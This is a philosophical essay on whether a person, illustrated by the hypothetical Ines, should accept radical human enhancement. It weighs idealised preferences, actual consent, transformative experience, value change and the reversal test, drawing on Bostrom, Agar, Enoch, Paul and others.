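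Bostrom does not claim to prove that posthuman goods are among anyone's values. The people now best placed to judge great capacities are not perfectly rational or perfectly informed, and they are not acquainted with capacities greater than any human has had. He says that even if everybody thought becoming posthuman was desirable, it might not be valuable on a theory like Lewis's.

Bostrom's evidence comes from within the human range. Gifted people seem at least as eager as others to develop their gifts, but that might be because they earn more money and esteem by doing so. To exclude these rewards, he imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with access to books, paints and musical instruments. He expects that those with the most ability would work at least as hard as the rest, though this is a guess, since nobody has run the experiment. If he is right, improvements remain worthwhile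 up to the top of the present human range, and it would be a strange coincidence if they stopped being worthwhile exactly there. The argument is fairly persuasive for capacities a little beyond the present limit, but less so for those far beyond it.

Agar objects to the use of Lewis's theory itself. He and Bostrom argued about it in a set of letters, *Human vs. Posthuman* (Hughes, Bostrom and Moreno, 2007). Agar says that Lewis was explaining the values people have now, not those they might acquire after a lobotomy, years of heroin or radical enhancement. He gives the example of a drunk woman who says she wants to drive home. If she fully imagined the drive, she would see that it was dangerous and inconsistent with her values. She has to imagine driving with her own abilities, and it is irrelevant that a perfect being might drive faultlessly when drunk. Agar thinks what posthumans enjoy is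 just as irrelevant to human musical values.

The disagreement is about what new faculties would do to a person. If a short-sighted woman gets glasses and loves the view from her window, we would naturally say she was always disposed to love it. If a drug made her love the wallpaper, we would learn nothing about what she valued before. Some posthuman faculties might work like the glasses and others like the drug, and it could be hard to tell which from the enthusiasm of the people who had them.

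In his letter, Bostrom relies less on unfamiliar goods. Agar had pointed out that dogs' superior noses give us no reason to adopt their taste in smells, and Bostrom agrees that we need not defer to dogs or to posthumans, who could be mistaken or corrupt. He claims that we would need posthuman capacities to fully realise some values we already recognise. Agar himself counts the elimination of horrible diseases as a universal value, and avoiding cancer is still desirable at seventy. Bostrom says that life expectancy would be about a thousand years if nobody died of disease and other causes of death stayed the same. In *Transhumanist Values*, he puts the gain from curing all heart disease and cancer at only six or seven years, so the larger figure presumably assumes an end to ageing as well.

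The step from "may be" to "are" is much shorter for health, because people know what health is and most of them want it. But they might not want everything that came with a thousand years of it. Agar suggests that very long lives could lead to overpopulation and force people to choose between living on and having children, and he thinks it would not be mad to prefer children. He also says there is nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman, but his own values make it wrong for him to become posthuman. If he is right about his values, he is one of the exceptions that Bostrom's second thesis allows. One therefore has to consider each part of uplift separately for each person to find out whether it is among that person's values.

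### Vaccari's objection

In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019), the philosopher Andrés Vaccari argues that the posthuman good is too little understood to give anyone a reason to pursue it. Bostrom wants people to choose enhancements by their own differing values. A posthuman world would therefore result from countless separate choices, and Vaccari adds that people's values change with their circumstances. So someone who favours becoming posthuman does not know what they are favouring, and for Vaccari "an unknown by definition cannot be a reason". He thinks Lewis's theory worsens the problem, because following it would mean acting on values people cannot yet understand.

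He also denies that greater capacities reliably make lives better. A child whose parents made her a mathematical genius might prefer to drink beer and watch soap operas. Vaccari borrows another example, Cynthia, whose unusual empathy would have made her a kind social worker, but who uses it to sell non-existent properties to vulnerable retirees.

The best reply is that people usually know something about a particular offer, even though the distant future of posthumanity is unknown. Vaccari himself says that he could agree to try kite-surfing without knowing what it is like, because he likes flying and expects it to be safe and fun. If Ines is offered fifty more healthy years, she likewise knows part of what she would be getting and can compare it with what she already cares about.

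A possibility can also be a reason to investigate. Bostrom imagines Beethoven and Goethe still alive and vigorous today. They might have become rigid old grumps, or they might have reached a maturity we can barely imagine. He thinks a serious chance of something precious is a reason to look for ways to find out. Oil companies similarly drill test wells without knowing whether there is any oil.

Bostrom compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and sea stretching to the horizon, and suggests that such a large country probably contains great riches. It probably contains swamps too, and Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched. The chance of finding better ways to live is therefore a good reason for a few people to try enhancements they can reverse, but a poor reason to enhance everyone.

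Vaccari's objection still applies to goods that nobody can describe. Ines might ideally want to practise some art that no human can understand, but she cannot use that preference to decide anything if no one can discover it. The objection is therefore strong against treating a remote posthuman condition as a goal, but much weaker against asking what one person would ideally want from a specific offer. Vaccari ends by recommending that people judge enhancements case by case, which is compatible with using idealised preferences to judge them.

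### What the view could settle for Ines

Ines might ideally want some kinds of uplift and not others, and each only up to a point, so a plain yes or no would leave out much of what she would want. Her ideal of contentment gives her a reason not to keep wanting more, but hardly a reason to want arthritis. Perhaps she would ideally want to stay healthy until 150 and remember everyone she had known, with no change to her emotions. She can judge some of this with her present abilities, since she knows what illness is like and which people she would hate to forget.

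The order of the changes would also matter. Better health would probably alter her values less than a new range of emotions would, so it could safely come early. Understanding herself better, including where her ideal of contentment came from, would help her judge the later changes. But if she began with a greatly increased capacity for joy, she might be so pleased with everything that her approval of the next step would mean little. Bostrom recommends careful, incremental exploration because people may not know which parts of themselves they would be willing to give up until they know the options better. He adds that they may learn from one another's experiences and from works of imagination.

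She would also need to know whether she could go back. Bostrom notes that someone with the capacity for a very long healthy life could stop using it at any point. Other changes would be harder to undo, because the changed person might not want to undo them. Ines could plan for this by trying a wider range of emotions for three months, then deciding again in her ordinary state once the effect wore off. This would work only if an ordinary mind could remember enough of the experience to judge it. James Hughes, who defends enhancement, asks in Hughes and colleagues when choosing to modify one's own brain becomes equivalent to selling oneself into slavery. A change that destroyed Ines's ability to reconsider would be a plausible example, and she might ideally want to avoid it however pleasant it was.

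### Refusal, choice and access

Suppose Ines would ideally want all the uplift on offer but still refuses it. Whether others may force it on her is a separate question. Her ideal preference may even count against forcing her, because her idealised self could advise her to accept and advise everyone else to leave the decision to her. Many people want to make their own choices in love and work even when others would choose better, and Ines could keep that wish however well informed she became. Forced uplift would also fail one of Bostrom's conditions for preserving a person's identity, which is that the person freely chooses each step.

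Nobody can consult the idealised Ines either, so anyone acting in her name would be relying on an estimate of her preferences. If her brother made the estimate, his own hopes for her would probably affect it. Ines would then be subject to a guardian's opinion again, and he might defend it with more confidence because he believed it was hers.

Bostrom does not infer a right to compel anyone, and he thinks it would be morally unacceptable to impose a single standard of improvement, because people have very different ideas of what would perfect them. On Lewis's theory, people can be wrong about what they value, so their disagreement alone does not show that each should decide for themselves. But Bostrom also argues that collective attempts to create better people have gone badly, citing the eugenics movement and Soviet totalitarianism, and this reason applies even if people are wrong about what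 they value. He would allow some limits where one person's choice substantially affects others, but thinks disgust at someone else's enhancement is not normally a good enough reason to interfere. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) likewise describes transhumanists as favouring wide availability of enhancement technologies and broad individual discretion over their use.

He uses "wide access" to mean that, ideally, everybody should have the opportunity to become posthuman. His reasons include fairness, solidarity and the relief of suffering, and he argues that the matter is urgent because 150,000 people die every day without having had the chance. He wants the opportunity to reach people who already exist. To show why, he imagines someone painlessly killing the whole population and replacing it with six billion similar people, which he thinks would be plainly wrong. These reasons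 support offering Ines uplift soon, but she could still turn it down.

But wide access could make uplift harder to refuse. Vaccari cites an example from the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen, in which a hundred people in identical situations compete for something scarce, such as jobs. If fifty of them enhance themselves and win a larger share, the others have to do the same to keep up. Suppose Ines's employer began to prefer uplifted staff, and she gave in. She would be making the choice that Railton's adviser would probably recommend, but she would be making it to keep her job.

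## The case for requiring the person's actual agreement

On a stricter view than Bostrom's or Railton's, uplifting a capable adult is permissible only if they actually agree. If Ines went on refusing, it would therefore be impermissible to uplift her, even if her idealised self would have said yes. If she gave in to her employer, people could reasonably doubt that she had agreed freely.

A surgeon who cuts a patient open with her permission does something that would otherwise be an assault. By agreeing, the patient changes what the surgeon may do, and philosophers call the ability to make such changes a normative power. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, David Enoch (2017) explains that merely imagined consent seems useless here because a power has its normal effect only when someone uses it. Even if we correctly predict what Ines would say if she knew more, she has still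 not given anyone permission.

### Why an imagined agreement does not bind

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this point against John Rawls in *The Original Position* (1973). Rawls had defended two principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they did not know their own talents, tastes or ambitions. Dworkin replied that nobody had ever made this agreement, and that a hypothetical contract is "not simply a pale form of an actual contract" but "no contract at all".

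Dworkin imagines two people playing poker who discover in the middle of a hand that the pack is a card short. One suggests throwing the hand in, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The second player would surely have agreed to the suggestion before the deal, but Dworkin thinks this shows only that it is fair and sensible. If the player could answer the argument from fairness, he would not also have to justify breaking a promise, because he never made one. In another example, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed to that price on Monday.

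The painting is an imperfect model for uplift, since the owner would have agreed out of ignorance, while the idealised Ines would agree because she knew more. Her hypothetical agreement is therefore better evidence of what is good for her. But the poker player's hypothetical agreement is also respectable, since he would have given it before he had a hand to protect, and Dworkin still gives it no force of its own.

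Dworkin allows that hypothetical consent can matter. If a doctor gives a transfusion to a man who is unconscious and bleeding, the fact that he would have consented if awake helps justify it. His will already favored the transfusion, so he loses nothing by not being asked. Ines, by contrast, is awake and inclined to refuse.

### The final say and deep commitments

Enoch agrees with Dworkin about part of what consent is for. He distinguishes two concerns people have in mind when they talk about autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over matters that are one's own to decide, and nonalienation is being able to live by one's own deep commitments.

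His example of sovereignty is a father whose daughter worries about his health and won't pass him the salt. He understands the risk, and the choice doesn't involve any of his deep commitments. But it is his body and his dinner, so if he insists, she should pass it. She can't justify refusing by saying that he would have decided differently under better conditions.

To isolate nonalienation, Enoch compares unconscious patients who need a transfusion and cannot have a say. One would have refused because he is terrified of needles, a fear he may want to be rid of. Another would have refused because of her Christian Science faith, which is central to how she sees herself. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the man without much worry, but that treating the woman is morally troubling even if it saves her life. Drawing on Frankfurt's second-order desires, he explains that the woman wants to have the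 desire that would make her refuse, while the man does not.

If both patients were awake and refusing, a transfusion would override each one's actual decision. In the woman's case, it would also go against something close to the core of who she is. Enoch claims that hypothetical consent can sometimes meet the concern for nonalienation but never the concern for sovereignty. He is unsure whether doctors may go ahead in either case, so he does not claim that actual consent always takes priority.

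Ines resembles the religious patient who is awake. She is deeply committed to her ideal of contentment, and she has made a decision. If she refused uplift only because of her mistake about friendship, it might suit her commitments very well, but anyone who imposed it would still be making a decision that was hers to make.

Even when the concern is nonalienation, an idealised preference counts only if the imagined conditions bring out commitments the person already has. Enoch stipulates that the religious patient would give up her faith if she were fully rational, but still finds treating her more troubling than treating the man. Railton's adviser would probably recommend uplift to Ines, partly because he knows her history and no longer holds her ideal of contentment. He may be right about her interests, but his recommendation does not show that uplift fits the commitments she now lives by.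 Lewis's account is more useful here because Ines keeps her ideal through the imagining it requires.

Another worry is that hypothetical consent adds no justification of its own. If Ines would accept uplift because it offers fifty more healthy years, the years themselves seem to be the reason for giving it to her. Enoch answers that a patient might accept a transfusion out of fear of death, duty to her family or the wish to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor need not know which, because it is enough that she would accept. Enoch admits that this answer is weaker when the imagined condition is that the person is rational, since we may then be asking what there is good reason to accept. By the same reasoning, "Ines would accept if she heard the evidence about friendship" is a claim about Ines, but "Ines would accept if she had unlimited powers of thought" may be little more than a claim that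 uplift is good.

Having the final say matters more in some decisions than in others. Enoch thinks it matters so much in sex that no hypothetical consent could make up for a refusal. It matters less with a transfusion, where there is a powerful reason to act for the patient's own good. Uplift could also do Ines a great deal of good, but it would alter the mind with which she made every later decision, which makes it more like the sex case than the salt case. Her friends also have time to talk to her. Enoch describes someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge who cannot understand a warning, and thinks it may be permissible to hold them back. That justification would end once an interpreter arrived, so it doesn't apply to Ines, who already speaks the same language as her friends.

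### Agreeing to what one cannot imagine

Anyone who insists on actual agreement has to show that people are able to give it, and uplift makes this doubtful. L. A. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, imagines that Dracula comes to you at midnight, offers to make you a vampire and gives you only a few moments to decide. All the vampires you have interviewed recommend it, including an old friend who found the idea of drinking blood disgusting before he changed and is sure you will be happy too. But he admits that only vampires can understand the value of being one, and you have to wonder whether the bite has twisted their desires.

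Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches people something they could not have learned without having it and also changes what they care about most. Her example is having a first child. A transformative choice is a choice about whether to have such an experience. Paul argues that people can't make these choices in the natural way, by picturing each future and comparing them, because they don't know what the new life will be like, who they will be when they live it, or what they will miss if they decline.

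Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, apply this to enhancement. They argue that a choice is rational by the chooser's own values only if the chooser has enough relevant information. In their view, nobody can have enough information about a transformative experience in advance, and some enhancements would be transformative, so people may be unable to choose those enhancements rationally. They compare the chooser to a game-show contestant who wants the box with more money in it but learns only that one box is orange and fluffy and the other is purple and shiny, which doesn't help the contestant choose.

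Their main examples are great increases in intelligence and in moral feeling. Someone thinking about losing a limb can read many accounts by people who have lost one, but no human has ever had an IQ of 500. Nor can anyone now imagine feeling as much for all of humanity as for their own family. People considering these changes later could read reports from those who went first, as later astronauts could. But Lyreskog and McKeown note that astronauts still find the sight of Earth from space transformative, despite earlier astronauts' accounts.

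They do not favour a ban, since people are allowed to have children or fly to the Moon without knowing what it will be like. They propose that a network of other people help each candidate decide, as family-planning groups help prospective parents.

The argument applies to refusal as well as acceptance, because Ines has no better idea of what she is turning down than a volunteer has of what he is accepting. If their ignorance invalidates both answers, the volunteer's permission is lost, but Ines still hasn't given hers, because an invalid refusal is not an agreement. So if consent required knowing what uplifted life is like, requiring actual agreement would rule out the most radical uplift for everyone, including people who beg for it.

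### Discovery, testimony and trials

Paul's own solution is to choose for the sake of discovery. People who cannot tell whether they would enjoy a new life may still know whether they want to find out what it is like and who they would become. Lyreskog and McKeown accept that someone could rationally choose enhancement for this reason, but say advocates of enhancement seldom give it. Bostrom's example of the tribe in the valley comes close, though he hopes for riches beyond the ridge as well as the chance to see what is there.

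Agnes Callard points out that a wish for discovery gives no way to rank one discovery above another (objection cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*). Ines's neighbour might be equally curious about a life of constant joy and a life of intense boredom. Discovery is a sufficient reason to agree for people who value it highly and can accept a bad result. Ines would rather not find out, so for her the prospect of discovery is a rational reason to refuse.

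Testimony can help a person decide even when it doesn't convey what the experience is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that pleases everyone who looks inside, though none of them can describe what they saw. It seems rational to look. Paul replies that a person who chooses this way relies on values other people have assigned, and that a choice about who to become should rest on the chooser's own values. This seems too strict as a condition on consent. Patients often accept treatments because other patients were glad of them, and we still say they agreed.

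Sarah Moss raises a more practical problem. Suppose half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one cannot apply the one-half figure to herself. Ines likewise needs to know how uplift went for people who prized contentment, and very few of the volunteers may be such people. She can rely more safely on facts that do not depend on enthusiasm, such as how often uplifted people still see their old friends.

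A trial period would give Ines evidence of her own. Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommends making big choices less abrupt and easier to reverse, for instance by living with someone before marrying them. Paul warns that a person can sometimes undo an act without undoing its effect. A month of greater intelligence, for example, might leave Ines with ambitions that her ordinary mind could neither satisfy nor forget. Blackford also favours small steps. He observes that most people's present values include some openness to change, which helps with everyday choices, but he doubts that this openness is enough for radical enhancement. Even a trial would require Ines's agreement, and she would have to agree again to each further step, because agreeing to a month of enhancement does not mean agreeing to it for life.

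The remaining reply is that people can consent to a risk they cannot picture, as long as they know they cannot picture it. James Stacey Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither ignorance nor false belief in itself makes a decision less autonomous. That is hard to accept without limits, because the woman who asks for the glass of petrol has not agreed to drink petrol. But she is mistaken about which act she is permitting, whereas a volunteer for uplift can know exactly what others will do to him and be ignorant only of how it will feel afterwards. He can also know that it may be permanent, that it may change what he values and that nobody can tell him what it is like. If he still says yes, he seems to have given permission, whether or not he has chosen well.

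This is the best answer to Lyreskog and McKeown, because they set a standard for rational choice, and people regularly give valid consent to things they have not chosen rationally. Ordinary opinion seems to support it. *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent*, a talk abstract from the Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities, reports a series of studies in which participants judged consent valid if the person had the capacity to decide, even if the decision was irrational or out of character. But the volunteer has to take seriously the warning that his values may change, and people may be bad at that.

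### How well people foresee changes in their values

The best-known evidence comes from *The end of history illusion*, by the psychologists Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013). They measured the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, and asked them how much they had changed in the past decade, how much they would change in the next, or both. They mainly compared the predictions of people of one age with the recollections of people ten years older. Young, middle-aged and older people all thought they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future. The researchers concluded that people tend to think they have now finally become who they will always be.

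The psychology writer Christian Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the researchers had relied on people's memories of their former selves instead of measuring actual change. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, the gap between remembered and predicted change would appear even if their predictions were accurate.

The journalist David Berreby reported another objection, from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Someone may expect to change a good deal without knowing which things will change. Suppose each of five things, such as her favourite food, music and hobby, has a 30% chance of changing within ten years. Her best prediction for each is "no change". But if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one will change is about 83%, so her answers can look like a denial of change even though each is the best prediction. Berreby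 noted that only one of the studies, on personality, asked people to estimate their past and future change in the same way.

In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) answered Jarrett's objection by comparing the changes people predicted in their personality, values and performance with the changes that followed and the changes they later recalled. On average, people underestimated both how much they would change and, later, how much they had changed. If memory generally errs in this direction, the 2013 method would have made the gap look too small, not too large. People also tended to overlook future changes for the worse, so they expected more improvement than they got.

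Other results are harder to apply to values. Harris and Busseri compared people's predicted and actual changes in life satisfaction over thirty years, but Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson disputed their analysis in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (2020). The Psychologist reported that Haas and Omura found, in data on about 5,000 middle-aged people in Japan and the United States, that the illusion differed in strength between the two cultures. But their participants rated things like health, work and finances, which can change while a person's values stay the same.

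There is fairly good evidence that people underestimate to some extent how much they will change, though all of it concerns ordinary life. People who offer uplift therefore have a reason to describe possible changes for the worse in detail, since volunteers are likely to neglect them. Ines may think that refusing uplift is the way to remain who she is, but ten more years of ordinary life could also weaken her ideal of contentment.

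### What Ines's refusal settles

Ines's refusal means that no one has permission to uplift her, even if she misheard the offer or was drunk when she answered. Whether her friends should ask again depends on how she reached her decision. If she misheard, they should. If she has listened to the evidence about friendship, understands that uplift might bring her things she cannot imagine, and still prefers the life she admires, they have no good reason to keep asking. A new offer would be reasonable if uplift became reversible, or after several years, because people change more than they expect, but her old refusal would stand until she withdrew it.

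Ines's friends can question her and still respect her final say. Enoch imagines a composer who seems to have made a mistake in a score. Others can try to convince her of the mistake, but if she insists the note is right, they cannot change it and claim to be respecting her sovereignty. Ines's friends may tell her that most uplifted people keep their friends. If they found her mother's diary, they could tell her that it might change how she sees her ideal of contentment, and ask whether she wanted to read it. She could refuse that too. If they raised the subject at every dinner until she gave in, they would be wearing her down rather than informing her.

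Manipulation bypasses her judgement. Her brother would manipulate her if he introduced her only to delighted volunteers and hid the ones with regrets, or if he put something in her tea that made her dissatisfied with her life. A useful test is whether the influence would still work if she could see all of it. The evidence about friendship would pass, since she could check where it came from and still find it convincing.

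Nudges are a less clear case. Thaler and Sunstein, who introduced the idea, defend arrangements such as enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out, arguing that the workers will be better off by their own judgement. Richard Pettigrew objects that a person's later judgement is a poor test when the choice changes what they value. If nearly everyone who has had uplift is glad of it, almost any trick that got people to accept it would pass this test. Enrolling people in uplift by default would also fail because someone who merely doesn't opt out has not agreed to it.

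Consent can be valid even when a person has been nudged towards it. The speaker in the Wellcome Centre talk thinks the studies of ordinary opinion weaken doubts about nudged consent, though it is unclear whether the participants had irreversible changes of character in mind. Ines's case is harder. Her employer hides nothing and leaves her able to think, but refusing could put her job at risk. If she agreed in order to keep her job, a doctor who knew this should at least find out whether she would still agree if the job were secure. Her agreement might be real enough to permit the procedure, but she could still have a just complaint against her employer.

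## The case for staying within what the person now values

Requiring Ines's agreement leaves the decision with her but gives her no guidance in making it. Suppose her job is safe and she is thinking the offer over honestly. She knows that nearly everyone who has had uplift is glad of it, and she may expect to be glad too. Agar's main argument against radical enhancement is that the prospect of being glad should not sway her much, because the enhancement would also change the standards by which she judged it.

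### Agar's argument

The argument is about prudence, or what is wise for the person choosing, and leaves aside fairness and the effects on society. It goes roughly as follows:

1. People should judge their options by what they value now, unless they have reason to give some future self authority over them.
2. Radical enhancement would alter a person's mind or body so much that they would have good reason to judge their experiences, beliefs and achievements differently.
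3. Some of the things that now matter most to them would therefore come to matter much less.
4. They would probably approve of the result, but by their new standards.
5. So their approval would not show that the change was good by the standards they had when they chose it, and those standards may give them reason to refuse.

Agar calls a change of this kind transformative. McBain (2014) explains that such a change both causes and justifies the new outlook, so the enhanced person need not be confused. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could evaluate 200 million positions a second. Someone who could do the same might be right to find human chess dull. They could win more prize money, but they would lose what Agar calls the internal goods of the game, such as the experience of slowly developing a talent for it.

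His best-known comparison is with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over sleeping people, who lose their capacity for love and ambition. These "pod people" are satisfied and want above all to convert everyone else. In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, the philosopher Ben Davies attributes to Agar the view that being a pod person is not objectively bad, but that a human would still make a mistake by becoming one, even if they knew they would be glad afterwards. If Ines asked a hundred pod people whether to join them, they would all say yes, but she would learn only that the conversion works.

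The film shows that approval can be worthless as evidence, but uplift might not resemble the conversion, since it could leave people's emotions intact. People have also feared changes that turned out well. Blackford points out that if our ancestors had foreseen the weakening of sexual taboos, or of many old reasons for going to war, they might have prevented it. Doing so would have been prudent by their own values. People can use Agar's argument to protect the values they have, but not to test whether those values are any good.

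Growing up also changes people's standards, and Agar does not think children should refuse it. Parents stop an eight-year-old from marrying or joining the army, however persuasive the child's reasons, because the future adult will be better informed. Agar thinks children are subject to the authority of their future adult selves because most of them want to grow up. He thinks adults who expect radical cognitive enhancement should likewise judge their present choices by what their enhanced selves will know, but those who do not expect it can ignore an imagined superior judge who finds their marriage or their love of Jane Austen worthless.

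This means the uplifted Ines's opinion counts only if Ines is going to have uplift, which is what she is trying to decide. If she plans to accept, that opinion supports accepting, and if she plans to decline, her present values support declining. Agar therefore needs another reason for adults to stay as they are, and he finds one in the stability of adult life. Children give up their childish interests when they grow up, but they gain the ability to make settled plans. Adults already have that ability and might lose it if they kept enhancing themselves.

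### Memory and relationships

Agar also thinks that radical enhancement could weaken a person's connection with their own past. The philosopher John Danaher sets out this argument in an analysis for the IEET, an institute concerned with emerging technologies. Brains store outlines of events rather than full recordings, and fill them in using background knowledge and present interests. Ronald Reagan reportedly forgot in his last years that he had been president. Agar speculates that the outlines of his presidency survived but that Reagan had lost much of the knowledge he needed to fill them in.

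Radical enhancement might have a similar effect by changing what seems worth remembering. Danaher was proud of having cycled 120 kilometres on the morning he wrote, but a far stronger future self might find the ride too trivial to recall. If memories of what mattered to someone help make them who they are, losing interest in those memories would threaten their identity. Agar's example is Anaplian, a character in Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter*, who cares less and less about her former self after a series of enhancements. But she came from a backward and patriarchal society, so she had other reasons to lose interest in her past.

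Agar claims only that there is a risk, mainly that people would become unwilling, rather than unable, to remember their former lives. An uplifted Ines could keep records of her old life, and a better memory might keep it vivid without them, but she might have no wish to revisit it.

Danaher compares the choice to starting to smoke. A young man who cares about his health can predict that his addicted future self will prefer to keep smoking. He cannot trust that self to look after his health, so he should either not start or find a way to limit what he can do later. An addict may come to regret the habit, which would confirm the young man's fear, but an uplifted Ines might regret nothing, so no one could judge from her later opinion whether her present fear was justified.

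Agar's prediction about relationships is easier to check. If only one member of a couple had radical cognitive enhancement, that person might grow bored with the interests they shared. The two could still love each other, but perhaps only as an adult and a child do, rather than as equals. If both were enhanced, Agar thinks their interests would probably diverge widely.

Davies finds no good reason to expect this. A couple who loved Bach might both move on to music that nobody can now imagine, but they would probably still share a love of music. Very intelligent people also enjoy food, sex, travel and simple games. He accepts that a gap in ability wider than any we now know could endanger a relationship. In Ines's world, the evidence that most uplifted people stay in touch with their old friends counts against Agar's prediction, although they could do so without still regarding each other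 as equals.

### Keeping what one already has

Davies finds support for Agar in the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought that people have reason to preserve valuable things even when they could replace them with better ones. For example, we have reason not to destroy a beautiful statue to make an even finer one. Cohen called this attitude a conservative bias, but he considered it reasonable. Davies thinks it is most convincing when applied to friendship. Someone who drops a friend on meeting a wittier person misunderstands friendship, partly because the new friend cannot replace the history shared with the old one.

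Agar bases his argument on values that belong to humans as a species, but Davies thinks the argument really depends on personal values. A young radical who fears growing up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father has reason to resist becoming one, even though ruthless capitalism is entirely human. Conversely, a person whose emotions have brought only trouble might not lose much by becoming a pod person. On this version of the argument, Ines's ideal of contentment counts because it is important to her, whether or not other humans share it.

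Davies also thinks a large enough benefit can outweigh the reason to keep what one has. Agar's worry arises only with very powerful enhancements, and their benefits may be large enough to justify the loss. So the argument gives Ines a reason to refuse, but she still has to weigh it against the benefits of uplift.

Agar also worries that if it is prudent to enhance oneself once, it may be prudent to keep doing so and never settle down. Davies imagines an endless beach that gets slightly better the further one walks. Some groups might walk forever, but most would eventually choose a good spot, knowing the choice was somewhat arbitrary. Others might reasonably sit down where they came in, as Ines wants to do.

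Davies thinks this case for refusal is much weaker when applied to longer life. Agar argues that people who did not age would have so much to lose by dying that they might avoid even a trip to the cinema. Davies doubts that they would calculate risks so carefully. Even if they did, they would still love the friends they were afraid to go out and meet. He compares them to Petra, who wants to hunt Sumatran tigers but gives up the idea on learning that it is illegal. She still wishes she could hunt them, but she would have lost that wish if someone had convinced her that hunting was cruel. Agar himself says that his argument about identity gives no grounds for rejecting radical life extension. Ines could therefore accept fifty more healthy years and refuse a greatly enhanced mind, both because she wants to go on caring about the people she loves.

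### Present values that favour change

Blackford agrees that people have to choose by their present values, because he doubts that any values have authority over people regardless of what they want. But he points out that people's present values may favour change. People often resent the limits of human life, and may do so by nature. Losing some of one's values would clearly be bad if one valued keeping them the same, but Blackford doubts that most people do.

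Ines may be an exception because of her ideal of contentment. A restless friend might have wanted since childhood to become a different person. If both chose by their present values, as Agar recommends, Ines might decline uplift and her friend might accept it.

Blackford also borrows Callard's distinction between aspiration and adventure. A medical student aspires to be a doctor, and has seen enough doctors to have some idea of how the work will change her. A young American who travels around Europe to "find herself" is on an adventure, because she does not know what she is looking for. Blackford thinks the first people to choose radical enhancement would be adventurers taking a high risk, but that once a society had many enhanced members, others could learn from them. Ines lives in such a society, so her choice is more like the medical student's, though she still cannot picture what uplifted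 people enjoy.

### The reversal test

Perhaps Ines simply dislikes change and has found a respectable reason for it. As Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), Danaher's blog, notes, many psychological studies have found that people are biased towards the status quo. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, offer a way to detect this bias in arguments about enhancement:

1. Find someone who thinks that raising a certain quantity, such as human intelligence, would be bad overall.
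2. Ask whether lowering it would also be bad overall.
3. If the person says yes, they are treating the present level as a local optimum, meaning that it is better than the levels just above and below it.
4. Only a few of the many possible levels can be local optima, so it would be surprising if the present level just happened to be one of them.
5. The person should therefore explain what is special about the present level. If they cannot, they should suspect that they are biased.

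A further version, the double reversal test, starts with a threat to the status quo. Suppose a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and doctors can offset the effect with a treatment that permanently raises intelligence. Most people would want the treatment. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than at the start. If people would not want to undo the treatment, it is hard to see why they would have objected to reaching the higher level directly. Bostrom and Ord use their method to conclude that the case for cognitive enhancement, judged by its consequences, is very strong.

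Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who proposed the reversal test, accept that preferring the status quo can be justified. *Reversal test*, an entry on the website LessWrong, quotes them as saying that people can meet the test's challenge to justify this preference "in many cases". The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that they overlooked one way of meeting it, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

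Agar's argument suggests how Ines might answer the reversal test. A happily married woman does not want to exchange her husband for a worse man or a better one. She keeps him because she loves him, and she need not think he is the best possible husband. Similarly, Ines formed her friendships and ideals with the abilities she has, and a large increase or decrease in those abilities could threaten these attachments. They give her a reason to favour her present level of ability, and the reversal test detects bias only where there is no such reason.

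But the double reversal test can show how far her objection extends. Suppose an illness threatened Ines's memory, doctors gave her a permanent treatment to compensate, and the illness then began to clear, so that her memory would end up slightly better than before. If she would not ask them to reverse the treatment, she can hardly object to a slightly better memory. The improvement could not have produced her answer, because she would be answering before it happened. But if recovery would leave her with a memory a thousand times better, she might well ask them to reverse the treatment.

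### Giving each self a weight

Agar lets the present self decide, while a volunteer who tells Ines "you'll be glad you did it" lets the future self decide. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes a compromise he developed after a long struggle over whether to adopt a child. His present values might favour remaining childless, while his values as a parent might favour having adopted. In his book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he proposed thinking of himself as a group of past, present and future selves, and choosing by a weighted average of their values.

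Leaving past selves aside, suppose the present Ines gives staying as she is a score of 8 and uplift a score of 3. The uplifted Ines would give staying 1 and uplift 9. Let *w* be the weight of the uplifted self, so that the present self has the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. The weighted scores are:

- Staying: 8(1 − *w*) + 1*w* = 8 − 7*w*
- Uplift: 3(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 3 + 6*w*

Uplift scores higher than staying when 3 + 6*w* is greater than 8 − 7*w*, so the uplifted self's weight, *w*, must exceed 5/13, or about 0.38. If both selves count equally, uplift scores 6 and staying scores 4.5. If the uplifted self has a weight of 0.2, uplift scores 4.2 and staying scores 6.6. Choosing entirely by present values gives the uplifted self no weight.

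This calculation assumes that a point on one self's scale is worth the same as a point on the other's. In standard decision theory, a person's scores show the order of their preferences and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but the unit is arbitrary, as it is with degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit. We could double the uplifted Ines's scores to 2 and 18 without changing her preferences, but uplift would then win once *w* exceeded 5/21, or about 0.24. If we halved her scores instead, *w* would have to exceed 5/9, so staying would win when both selves counted equally.

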